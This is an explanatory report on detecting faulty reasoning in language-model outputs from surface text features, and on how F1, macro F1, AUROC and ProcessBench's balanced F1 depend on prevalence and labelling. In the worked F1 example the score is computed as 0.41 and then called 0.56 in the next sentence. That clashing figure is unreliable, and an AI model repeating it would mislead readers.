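# Detecting Faulty Reasoning in Model Outputs from Surface Text Features, and What the Limits Mean for Evaluation

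## Kinds of faulty reasoning and kinds of surface feature

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually write some reasoning before or alongside their answers, from a one-line justification to a chain of thought thousands of words long. Evaluators want to know whether this reasoning is sound, because students learn from it and developers train other models on it, but the volume of text makes it hard to check. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four models label teachers' remarks in mathematics lessons, which produced 30,300 labels, each with a short justification. One person spending thirty seconds on each would need about 250 hours to read them all.

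Some evaluators try to detect faulty reasoning from easily measured features of the text. They count words like "might" and "because", or measure length, and flag outputs that resemble past mistakes. Whether this works depends on what counts as a mistake and what information the detector may use, and researchers have not been consistent about either.

### Three faults

Reasoning text is faulty if it contains a wrong step, a missing step or an unverifiable claim.

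A reasoning step is wrong if it is false or does not follow from what precedes it. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) separates calculation errors, such as an arithmetic slip, from reasoning errors, such as a misapplied rule. A misapplied rule can still produce a true statement. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give the example of a solution that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6 in the numerator and denominator. The fraction does equal 1/4, but the step is wrong because crossing out digits is not a valid operation.

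A missing step is one that the conclusion depends on but the text omits. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, give a hypothetical solution that includes the line "Next, we add 42 to 16" when nothing earlier explains where the 42 came from. In proofs, a stock phrase often replaces the missing step. The grading instructions in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) list examples, including "it is clear that" before a non-trivial result and "by induction" where no induction follows.

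Convention partly determines how much a text may leave out. Those same instructions ask for the detail a competition submission would need, and a competition judge is stricter than a colleague. Lee and Hockenmaier mention a trivial-looking premise, "A part of something is present in that something", which one group of annotators marked as necessary and another did not. Careful readers will disagree about some missing steps, although they would agree about simple arithmetic.

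An unverifiable claim is one that the reader cannot check from the text and the sources it gives, though it may well be true. The factuality rubric in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) rates false and unsupported statements on a single five-point scale, with completely unsupported claims at the bottom next to major errors. That is reasonable for a score, but it hides a difference that matters to reviewers, who can refute a false claim but have to ask for a source when a claim is unverifiable.

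Missing steps and unverifiable claims overlap, so it helps to classify a gap by what a reader would need to fill it. Mang and colleagues describe a solution that assumes without proof that a triangle is equilateral, in a problem where the equilateral triangle does have the largest area. A competent reader could prove that from the problem, so a step is missing. A claim is unverifiable if filling the gap requires information that neither the question nor the text supplies.

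Human-written reasoning contains these faults too. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examines 39 steps in human-written derivations that failed a check in formal logic. Manual inspection found that 21 of them contained real human errors, including omitted conditions and unsupported information. The other 18 failed because of bad translations into logic or errors in the dataset's annotations, so nearly half the failures were false alarms.

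*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts redundant steps as a reasoning flaw, alongside omitted ones. This report does not count a text as faulty just because it is long-winded, since the argument still stands without the redundant steps. The distinction matters because length is one of the easiest features to measure.

### Right answers, wrong answers and two kinds of label

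A fault in the reasoning does not settle whether the final answer is right. All four combinations occur:

| | Sound reasoning | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Every needed step is there and holds | 16/64 becomes 1/4 by striking out the sixes |
| **Wrong answer** | A good argument meets a bad or too narrow answer key | An early slip carries through to the end |

Right answers with faulty reasoning are the most studied kind, and they go by several names. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) uses the label "lucky guess" in its annotation scheme, and *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses "flawed positive". *FAPO* formally defines a flawed positive as a response whose answer matches the reference but in which at least one of the steps x₁ to xₙ is logically invalid. Read literally, this definition covers wrong steps but not missing ones, which are not among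 x₁ to xₙ, although the paper does treat jumps in the reasoning as a flaw.

Ding and colleagues had one open model judge solutions by three others that had reached the right answer on a set of mathematics problems, and it found flaws in 20% to 40% of them. This is a rough figure, because the same paper reports that many model judges object to things like unsimplified fractions. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, applied a stricter test to 200 olympiad-level problems. A solution passed only if the answer was right and four further model judges, each checking for one kind of flaw, found none. Grok 3 mini gave the right answer 71.5% of the time but passed only 6.0% of the time, so the judges found flaws in more than nine in ten of its solutions with right answers. OpenAI's o3 gave the right answer 37.0% of the time and passed 21.0% of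 the time. Both are 2025 models, and on these problems trying a few numbers can suggest the answer without proving it.

Mang and colleagues tested stronger models on 32 questions, chosen because a small model had only ever reached the right answer to them through faulty reasoning. The reasoning was faulty in four of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. In the more recent *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions by frontier models in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and confirmed a shortcut in 35.2%. The researchers had deliberately loaded that sample with suspicious cases, so it does not estimate a general rate. The other figures do not either, because each depends on the problems chosen and on how strict the judge was. They do show that a right answer does not prove the argument was sound.

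Wrong answers with sound reasoning are rarer. In a purely deductive problem, a complete and sound argument must reach the correct answer, so if it is marked wrong, the answer key is usually at fault. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Another question, on metal fatigue, requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The key uses ten million, but one million is just as standard, and a model that picks one million is marked wrong for something unrelated to the quality of its reasoning. Where the reference answer is a human judgement, as with labels for classroom talk, a decent argument is presumably more likely to reach an answer that differs from the key.

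Researchers record these outcomes with two kinds of label. An answer label records only whether the final answer is right. Most studies of surface features rely on answer labels, which are easy to collect. In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) used an automatic grader for one of their two benchmarks, with instructions that it need not consider the intermediate steps. Ahtisham and colleagues likewise recorded only whether the model had picked the same label as the human experts, though their abstract refers to "faulty reasoning". A detector's published score, whether F1 or another metric, measures how well it predicts the kind of label the study used.

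A step label records whether a given step is sound. The benchmark Hard2Verify has 1,860 expert-written step labels for 200 solutions. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) counts a solution as valid only if every step in it has a clean label, which leaves 42 of the 200. On a second look, its researchers reclassified five of the 42 as invalid because they contained a false step or left out a necessary part of the argument. Step labels have no obvious way to record such an omission, since each label is attached to a written step.

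Some annotators stop at the first error. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific problems, three people marked where each solution first went wrong and what type of error it was. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) justifies stopping there in its auditing instructions by noting that later steps may depend on the faulty one. *LSR-Ben* also excluded every solution that had a wrong answer but reasoning the annotators judged correct. This is a sensible way to clean a dataset, but it means that combination never appears in the benchmark.

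### Sound arguments and true accounts

A sound argument can still be a poor account of how the model got its answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, keep the two apart. Reasoning text is valid if its steps are correct and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. It is faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on. Text can have either property without the other. (Lee and Hockenmaier point out that many authors use "faithful" for plain consistency with the question and the earlier steps, so the word needs care.)

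An experiment by Mang and colleagues shows why the distinction matters. They made a small model output only a final answer and checked whether the right one was among its 64 most likely candidates. It was for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark, and for 83% of problems where the model's written solution had jumped to the right result without deriving it. So a model can have the right answer among its likely candidates before it writes any argument, and the argument it then writes might be flawless.

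Checking the written steps does not show whether they produced the answer. Testing that requires an intervention, and Nwadike and colleagues suggest changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. Annotators sometimes try to judge from the text whether reasoning looks reverse-engineered from the answer, and *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* has a category for it, but they can observe only how the text looks. Ahtisham and colleagues assume nothing about whether their models' justifications are faithful. One can assess an argument without knowing what produced it.

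### What counts as a surface feature

A surface feature is a property that a program computes from words, punctuation, length or layout without following the argument. The simplest is length, measured in words or sentences. Counts of connectives such as "because" and "therefore" are nearly as simple.

Hedges are words or phrases that mark uncertainty. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues compute the hedge rate as the share of sentences with at least one hedge. Their list has the expected "might", "possibly" and "it seems that", but also "would", "should", "nearly" and "essentially", so a sentence like "this would give x = 3" counts as hedged even if it expresses no doubt.

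TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) weights word frequencies by rarity. In the basic version, a word's weight in a text is the number of times it occurs there multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. If 950 of 1,000 justifications contain "teacher" and 20 contain "verbatim", then with natural logarithms each occurrence of "teacher" adds about 0.05 to that word's weight, and each occurrence of "verbatim" adds about 3.9. Ahtisham and colleagues turned every justification into a list of up to 3,227 such weights, one for each word in the vocabulary. The list doesn't record word order, so "the teacher repeats the student" and "the student repeats the teacher" produce the same weights.

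Dictionary methods group words by meaning and count the words in each group. The best-known program, LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), uses psychological categories. Ahtisham and colleagues used it to count words for causation ("because", "therefore"), differentiation ("but", "except"), tentativeness ("might", "possibly") and insight ("think", "realize"). Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) built a smaller dictionary of this kind in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. Their score is the number of confidence words, such as "clearly", minus the number of uncertainty words, such as "perhaps", per 100 words of text. A 50-word explanation with two confidence words and one uncertainty word scores 2.

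Many of these measures come from stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, and none was made to find bad arguments. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) uses length, vocabulary range, connectives and negation to capture the habits of individual annotators. It calls these features "intentionally shallow".

### Borderline cases

Several other methods are meant to find errors without an expert reader, but each either needs something beyond the output's text or follows the argument in that text, so they are not surface features of a single output.

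Checking agreement between repeated samples requires more than one output per question. The evaluator puts the same question to the model several times and distrusts answers that do not recur, and each sample adds computation. Ling and colleagues use a version based on word counts, in which they generate five solutions and drop steps whose vocabulary is unusual within the set. The counting is shallow, but it requires four extra solutions to every question. TF-IDF also draws on other texts, but the evaluator fixes the weights once and can then score a new output alone.

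Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to possible words or word fragments as it writes. Evaluators often summarise them as entropy, −Σ p log p, which is high when the probability is spread across many options. Two models can produce the same sentence with very different probabilities, so entropy can't be determined from the text alone. Hidden states, the activations inside the network, are even further removed from the text, and reading them requires access to the model's weights.

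A language model used as a judge needs only the output's text, but it may also follow the argument, which is usually why one is used. A few measures fall between surface counts and judgments of the argument. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues asked a model to rate the most positive and the most negative emotion in each chain of thought. Tone is a shallow property, but the ratings may also reflect the rating model's understanding of how the argument was going, so it is safer to keep them separate from plain counts.

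### One coat, four solutions

A shop cuts the price of an £80 coat by 25%, then cuts the reduced price by another 10%. What does the coat cost? Here are four replies, with three surface features counted for each. Only "so" counts as a connective.

| Reply | Reasoning text | Words | Hedges | "So" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 25% of 80 is 20, so the price falls to 60. Then 10% of 60 is 6, so the coat costs £54. | 22 | 0 | 2 |
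| Wrong step | 25% of 80 is 20, so the price falls to 60. Then 10% of 80 is 8, so the coat costs £52. | 22 | 0 | 2 |
| Missing step | 25% of 80 is 20, so the price falls to 60. The coat costs £54. | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Unverifiable claim | Shop policy counts a double cut as 32.5% off. 32.5% of 80 is 26, so the coat costs £54. | 19 | 0 | 1 |

The sound reply and the one with the wrong step differ in three digits. They have the same length in characters and the same hedges and connectives, so any detector that uses only those features must give them the same score, however much data it was trained on. Adding "probably" to the sound reply would raise its hedge rate without changing its arithmetic.

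A TF-IDF model that keeps numerals would count the second "80". But if the shop had taken both cuts off the original price, "10% of 80 is 8" would be correct, and so would the answer of £52. The counts can't show whether the step is sound, because that depends on the question, which they don't include.

The reply that rests on shop policy is odd in a different way. Successive cuts of 25% and 10% do come to 32.5%, but the reply justifies this figure with a policy that the question never mentions. A reader who works out the figure is supplying an argument that the reply doesn't give.

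Three of these four replies are faulty, but answer labels would mark only the one that ends in £52 as bad. A detector trained on answer labels would therefore learn to treat the missing step and the invented policy as good work. Step labels would work better, but they might not catch the missing step, because both sentences of that reply are true and an annotator who checks them one at a time could pass them both.

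## What an F1 score says about a detector

Researchers test a detector by comparing its flags with labels, and they usually summarize the comparison in one number. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) notes that researchers often use F1 when one class is rare. Accuracy is misleading in that case because, if 2% of outputs are faulty, a detector that never flags anything is right 98% of the time. F1 avoids this problem by giving that detector a score of zero. But F1 also depends heavily on how many faulty outputs the test set contains, and several different formulas are called F1.

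### From counts to scores

Take an invented detector that flags 85% of faulty outputs and 25% of sound ones. If it runs on 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty, the counts are:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 85 (true positives, TP) | 225 (false positives, FP) | 310 |
| **Not flagged** | 15 (false negatives, FN) | 675 (true negatives, TN) | 690 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

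Four scores follow from them:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 85/100 = 0.85
- False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 225/900 = 0.25
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 85/310 = 0.27
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 170/410 = 0.41

The F1 score, 0.56 here, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the smaller of the two than an ordinary average would be. The formula leaves out true negatives, so the 675 sound outputs that the detector did not flag do not directly raise the score.

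Recall uses only the faulty column of the table and the false-alarm rate only the sound column, so neither changes if the test set has more or fewer faulty outputs of the same sort. Precision combines the two columns and does change. For prevalence p, recall r and false-alarm rate f:

- Precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)
- F1 = 2pr / (p + pr + (1 − p)f)

A detector that flags everything has r = 1 and f = 1. Its precision is then p, and its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). Here are both detectors at three levels of prevalence, again with 1,000 outputs:

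| Prevalence | TP, invented detector | FP, invented detector | Precision, invented detector | F1, invented detector | F1, flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 425 | 125 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 85 | 225 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 2% | 17 | 245 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The hypothetical detector distinguishes faulty outputs from sound ones equally well in every row. Its F1 falls from 0.81 to 0.12 because sound outputs increasingly outnumber faulty ones, and it still wrongly flags a quarter of the sound ones. A reader who compares two papers by F1 alone could easily prefer the worse detector if it was tested on a collection with a larger share of faulty outputs.

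Flagging everything is also the right baseline for F1, because Lipton and colleagues prove that a detector that has learned nothing maximizes its expected F1 by flagging every output. If a share p of outputs are faulty and the detector flags a share q at random, its expected F1 is 2pq / (p + q), which rises with q. A developer who tunes a useless detector for F1 will therefore end up with one that flags everything. On a balanced test set it will score 0.67, which can look like partial success even though the detector has no information about which outputs are faulty.

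The choice of label also changes this baseline. For *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues collected 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems by language models and had experts mark the first wrong step in each, if there was one. For the hardest part of the benchmark, they picked 500 solutions with right final answers and 500 with wrong ones. The experts found errors in 759 of these 1,000 solutions. Flagging all 1,000 would give an F1 score of 0.67 with labels based on the final answers and 0.86 with the experts' labels.

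### Swapping the positive class

"Positive" in these formulas means the class the detector is meant to find. If a researcher treats sound outputs as the positive class, true negatives replace true positives and F1 becomes 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN). The invented detector then scores 0.85 instead of 0.41 at 10% prevalence, and 0.86 instead of 0.12 at 2%. Its flags are the same either way, but when faults are rare, there are many more sound outputs for it to classify correctly.

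Papers on checking mathematical proofs often use "positive" for a sound proof. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), the true positive rate is the share of correct proofs that the checker accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of erroneous proofs that it catches. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), by contrast, explicitly defines a positive in its whole-proof results as a proof with at least one incorrect step. Either definition is fine if the reader knows which one is used.

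Macro-averaged F1 is meant to avoid the choice by giving both classes equal weight. The usual version takes the unweighted average of the two classes' F1 scores, which gives the invented detector 0.80, 0.63 and 0.49 at the three levels of prevalence. It falls less steeply than F1 for faulty outputs.

A second formula is also called macro F1. It averages precision and recall separately over the two classes, then takes the harmonic mean of those averages. At 2% prevalence, this gives the invented detector 0.64 instead of 0.49. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, prove that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5 and show that they can rank the same classifiers differently. They also tested random guessing on 1,000 artificial datasets with a 95/5 class split. The highest score was about 0.41 under the usual version and about 0.56 under the other. They recommend the usual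 version and ask researchers to at least say which one they used.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) reviews 42 papers describing classification tasks at SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions. Macro F1 was the most frequent metric, but only 23.8% of the papers gave a formula for the metric they used. One competing team reported that it had trained and validated its system without realising that the organisers computed macro F1 differently.

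### AUROC and the threshold in use

Most detectors produce a score for each output, and someone then picks a threshold above which an output gets a flag. A lower threshold raises recall and the false-alarm rate together. Plotting recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it. Equivalently, with ties counting as half:

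AUROC = P(faulty output scores higher than sound output) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

This definition draws one faulty and one sound output at random, so it makes no difference how common each kind is. Prevalence drops out, which makes AUROC a better basis than F1 for comparing detectors across test sets. (It can still change if the faults themselves are of a different kind, or if the sound texts are.)

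AUROC's drawback is that it averages over thresholds nobody would use. Suppose the invented detector gives only two scores, one for flagged outputs and one for the rest. Its AUROC is then (1 + 0.85 − 0.25)/2 = 0.80. A second detector that flags 60% of faulty outputs and no sound ones has the same AUROC, (1 + 0.60 − 0)/2 = 0.80. At 2% prevalence, however, the second detector's F1 is 0.75, against 0.12 for the invented one. An evaluator who needs to avoid false alarms would prefer the second detector but couldn't tell the two apart by AUROC.

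Unlike AUROC, F1 describes a detector at a single threshold and can change a lot when the threshold moves. In an experiment on an artificial, very unbalanced dataset, *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) reports that the best classifier reached an F1 of 58.0% with its default threshold and 67.5% after tuning. AUROC would not have changed, because moving the threshold does not change the order of the scores.

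Tuning for F1 also commits the evaluator to a particular trade-off between misses and false alarms. Lipton and colleagues show that if a detector's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the detector's best achievable F1. If that best F1 is 0.40, the detector flags every output with at least a 20% chance of being faulty. The threshold can never exceed 50%, however harmful a false alarm may be. The threshold also depends on the rest of the batch, so the detector might flag an output in one collection but not flag the same output, with the same score, in another.

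### Another quantity called F1

Benchmarks for step-level checks often report an "F1" that contains no precision. *ProcessBench* asks a model to name the earliest wrong step in a solution or to declare all the steps correct. Zheng and colleagues compute accuracy on the faulty solutions and accuracy on the sound ones, and define F1 as the harmonic mean of the two:

ProcessBench F1 = 2 × A(faulty) × A(sound) / (A(faulty) + A(sound))

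The F1 score is meant to penalise both models that reject every solution and models that find no errors, and it does. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct located the error in 32.4% of the faulty solutions from one olympiad-level set but passed only 1.5% of the sound ones, for an F1 of 2.8 on a scale of 100. On grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct passed every sound solution but located only 15.5% of the errors, for an F1 of 26.8.

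For the invented detector, assume that a flag on a faulty solution counts as a correct location. Accuracy is then 0.85 on faulty solutions and 0.75 on sound ones, so the ProcessBench F1 is 1.275/1.60, or 0.80. Prevalence doesn't affect this score, because each accuracy is calculated within one class. A detector that flags everything scores 0, because its accuracy on sound solutions is 0. On a balanced test set, ordinary F1 happens to be almost the same (0.81), so the two are easy to confuse, but at 2% prevalence ordinary F1 is 0.12.

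Assuming that the invented detector locates every fault it flags is generous, because a detector based on length or word counts normally scores a whole text and doesn't point to any step. Even models that read the argument score much lower when they have to find the error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used the same harmonic mean for both tasks. GPT-5 scored 89.5 at judging whether a whole solution was correct and 69.7 at naming the first error, and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 85.5 to 52.5. Some of the gap may come from the prompts, which differed between the tasks. If the invented detector located 70% of the faults it flagged, its ProcessBench F1 would fall from 0.80 to 0.66.

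Pandit and colleagues call this score "Balanced F1" and point out that it is what *ProcessBench* calls F1. The new name is clearer, and *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* uses it as well. Elsewhere the confusion persists:

- *MPBench* (2025) describes the ProcessBench metric as "negative F1", which normally means ordinary F1 with errors as the positive class. Its own headline score is an equally weighted average of that and F1 for correct steps, in other words macro F1.
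- *PRMBench* (2025) also adds the two class-wise F1 scores, but with weights designed to spread the tested models as far apart as possible.
- Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, report an "F1-score" on two parts of ProcessBench and once call it "Macro F1". They put random guessing at 39.1 and 32.7. A coin flip would get about 40 and 33 under ordinary F1 with sound solutions as the positive class, but 50 under the ProcessBench formula if location didn't matter. Their scores are therefore probably ordinary F1, though this is only an inference from the baselines.

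Models with similar F1 scores can make different kinds of mistakes. On the olympiad-level set where Llama did so badly, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 57.8 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 54.6. QwQ located 61.4% of the errors but passed only 54.6% of the sound solutions, while Qwen2.5 located 38.7% of the errors and passed 92.6% of the sound solutions. *ProcessBench* reports both accuracies, so readers can see this difference.

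### What to report alongside F1

An F1 score is interpretable only if the paper also states:

- the formula, and which class is positive
- whether the labels record right answers or sound reasoning
- whether the score counts steps or whole outputs
- the prevalence in the test set, and whether the researchers fixed it by design
- the threshold, and which data they used to choose it

An F1 score depends on whether steps or whole solutions are being scored. In *Hard2Verify*, 42% of the steps are wrong, but 79% of the solutions contain at least one wrong step. A detector that flagged everything would score an F1 of 0.59 by step and 0.88 by solution. The score also depends on the data used to choose the threshold, because tuning it on the test set inflates the result. Zheng and colleagues chose thresholds on the grade-school problems, then separately reported the results with the best threshold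 for each set. For one scorer, Skywork-PRM-7B, using the best threshold raised the ProcessBench F1 on an olympiad-level set from 22.9 to 27.1, which they treat as an upper bound.

The simplest remedy is to print the four counts, from which a reader can compute every score above except AUROC and the location-based one. F1 and prevalence are not enough, because an F1 of 0.81 at 50% prevalence fits both the invented detector and one with recall of 0.68 and no false alarms. Only the second would still score 0.81 at 2% prevalence.

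Opitz recommends reporting recall for each class when there are only a few classes. In a two-class problem, that means reporting recall and one minus the false-alarm rate. A reader can use these to estimate precision at the prevalence they expect in their own data. He cautions that the estimate is idealised because it ignores other changes in the data. For example, a detector tested on a small model's algebra slips may well have a different recall on a stronger model's subtler mistakes.

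Counts also show how much evidence is behind a score. In a test of 1,000 outputs at 2% prevalence, a recall of 0.85 means the detector caught 17 of the 20 faulty outputs, and one more miss would lower recall to 0.80.

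## How well words, style and length predict errors

Published scores for surface-feature detectors range from far above guessing to slightly below it. The scores depend heavily on the subject of the questions and on whether the text is a one-line justification or a long chain of thought. All but one of the studies here use labels for whether the answer is correct, so their scores measure how well the detectors predict wrong answers, not faulty reasoning.

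### Word counts

Ahtisham and colleagues report one of the better results, on their 30,300 classroom labels. The four models (GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) labeled remarks in 63 lesson transcripts using definitions of six "talk moves". These are things teachers do to get students to reason aloud, such as restating a student's words or pressing for a justification. The models had to explain a label only when it identified a move in a remark. The researchers marked each label right or wrong by comparing it with the one trained mathematics educators had given.

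They then trained five kinds of classifier to predict that mark from the TF-IDF weights of the words in the explanation. The best was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees. On 6,110 labels held out of training, it had a precision of 0.807, a recall of 0.854 and an F1 of 0.83. The other four scored between 0.79 and 0.81. Because the models explained only the moves they reported, the detector can catch a move that a model wrongly reported, but not one that it missed.

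The recall of 0.854 is probably the share of correct labels that the classifier identified, although the researchers describe it in the abstract as the share of incorrect labels. According to the results section, the high recall reduces the risk of discarding valid talk moves, which makes sense only if correct labels are the positive class. The researchers also call their target variable "IsCorrect", and most software treats a value of 1, here a correct label, as positive.

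The class balance can also be calculated from the published figures. If a share p of the labels are positive, the classifier misses 0.146p of all labels and wrongly marks 0.854p × (1/0.807 − 1), or 0.204p, as positive. These errors add up to the 18.9% of labels it got wrong, so p is 0.189/0.350, or 54%. The figures for the other four classifiers give the same result.

On the likelier reading, 46% of the models' labels were wrong. The random forest flagged about 2,140 of the 2,810 wrong labels (76%) and 480 of the 3,300 right ones (15%). Its F1 for errors is 0.79, compared with 0.63 for flagging everything. If errors are the positive class after all, the two scores are 0.83 and 0.70. Either way, the detector's flags are clearly informative about errors, but the headline figure probably overstates how well it finds them.

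In their published paper, Ahtisham and colleagues kept all the remarks from a transcript on the same side of the split between training and test data. Without this precaution, the result could have been inflated. Several models labelled the same remark, and their explanations often repeat its words, so a classifier trained on one model's explanation and tested on another's could learn that a particular remark was hard, which is no help with new remarks. The researchers don't mention the precaution in their earlier preprint, but the scores and set sizes there are identical, so they probably just left it out of the description. The test set is also slightly larger than an exact fifth of the data (6,110 labels instead of 6,060), as one would expect if whole transcripts had to stay together.

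A fifth of 63 transcripts is only about a dozen lessons, though. The published margin of ±0.009 on F1 is roughly what one would get if all 6,110 labels were independent. They aren't, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The average also hides a lot of variation. F1 exceeded 0.85 on labels from o3 and GPT-5 but was 0.75 on those from Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that wrong explanations come to resemble right ones as models write more fluently, so the method may work less well on better models. They also trained a separate random forest for each talk move:

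- Pressing for accuracy: F1 of 0.86
- Restating: 0.78
- Pressing for reasoning: 0.48
- Getting students to relate to another's ideas: 0.46 (the general classifier had managed only 0.15)

They conclude that moves with telltale keywords, such as "verbatim" for restating, are easier to check than moves that require inference. This is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the F1 scores without the class balance for each move. If right labels are the positive class and only one in ten labels for some move is right, a detector as good as the overall one would have an F1 of 0.43 on that move. A score of 0.46 could therefore mean either that the detector was weak or that the models were usually wrong about that move.

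Vanhoyweghen and colleagues tested word counts on much longer texts, the full chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models correctly answered about 70% of the 4,428 mathematics problems in Omni-MATH and about 9% of 2,088 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam. For each common word, the researchers compared the accuracy of responses that contained it with the average. Responses containing "complexity", "guess", "stuck" or "hard" were the least accurate. Those containing "guess" were right about two-thirds as often as the average response.

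The researchers then trained a small neural network on the 25 words with the most consistent link to wrong answers, and tested it on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In the run for which they print the counts, the results were:

| Benchmark | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | F1 for errors | F1, flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 355 of 517 | 172 of 517 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
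| Humanity's Last Exam | 40 of 70 | 24 of 70 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The network is somewhat more useful than its F1 score suggests. It was right about 68% of the time on Omni-MATH and 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, where guessing would get 50%, so the words carry some information, though much less than those in the classroom explanations. A simpler rule, which flags any response containing one of the five worst words, was almost as accurate, at 65% and 61%.

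A network trained on one benchmark was right 61% to 62% of the time on the other, which Vanhoyweghen and colleagues take as evidence that the word list generalises. But they chose the words by how well each word predicted errors on both benchmarks, apparently using all the responses. The test data therefore influenced the detector, and the accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high.

Both research groups broadly argue that counting words, unlike repeated sampling or reading hidden states, takes almost no compute and works on any provider's text, provided the reasoning is visible. Ahtisham and colleagues propose accepting the labels that the classifier marks as safe and sending the others to a person or a more specialised check.

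Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also report that word counts predicted errors better than the models' own stated confidence, but their test used confidence in a way that made it a weak baseline. They turned each confidence figure into a prediction by flipping a coin weighted by that figure. Since the models claimed to be confident about nearly everything, this method flagged only one of the 140 test answers from Humanity's Last Exam. A tuned threshold, such as flagging every answer with stated confidence below 95%, might have done better.

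### Hedges

In the classroom data, tentative words were more frequent in explanations of wrong labels, by a factor of five according to the abstract by Ahtisham and colleagues. Even with a ratio like this, tentative words can be a very weak way to detect errors. If they are rare in both groups, most explanations of wrong labels will contain none. A large sample also makes even a small difference in averages statistically significant.

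Vanhoyweghen and colleagues report correlations between the hedge rate and whether the answer was right, which give a better idea of the size of the effect:

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | −0.24 | −0.14 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | −0.10 | −0.04 |

All four correlations have the expected sign, but they are small, and the last is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The squared correlation, which is the share of variance that a straight-line fit accounts for, is about 6% at best and 0.2% at worst. Adding the hedge rate to the 25-word network did not noticeably improve it. The median chain of thought had a hedge in about 10% of its sentences on Omni-MATH and 20% on Humanity's Last Exam, the harder benchmark, so a threshold chosen on the first would flag far more outputs on the second.

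Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence on how often errors come without a hedge, in *Wrong with Confidence*. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), once in full and once without the name or detail that identified the subject. One question about Geronimo, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two of the researchers coded the replies as hedged, qualified or assertive.

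Of the answers that the models attempted, 24.7% of the wrong ones and 11.1% of the right ones contained a hedge. The three-level code had an AUROC of 0.56. Flagging every hedged answer as wrong would catch about a quarter of the errors (recall 0.25), with a precision of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.36. Flagging every attempted answer would give a higher F1 of 0.61, because about 44% of them were wrong.

The share of wrong answers that were unhedged ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. It hardly depended on whether the model had enough information to answer. Removing the detail that identified which chief the question was about raised the error rate among attempted answers from 39.1% to 52.0%, but the share of wrong answers that were hedged rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference that could easily be chance.

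These results cover only hedges in concise answers, which the models gave with their reasoning turned off or down as far as possible. Models may well hedge more in a long chain of thought. The coding was also stricter than a typical word list. Sadi and colleagues put "likely" and "generally" in the qualified category, while Vanhoyweghen and colleagues count both as hedges. A program using the longer list would find more hedges in both wrong and right answers.

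Even people found it difficult to decide what counts as a hedge. When the two raters first scored the replies, their Cohen's kappa was 0.498, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They reread the definitions, scored the replies again and agreed completely.

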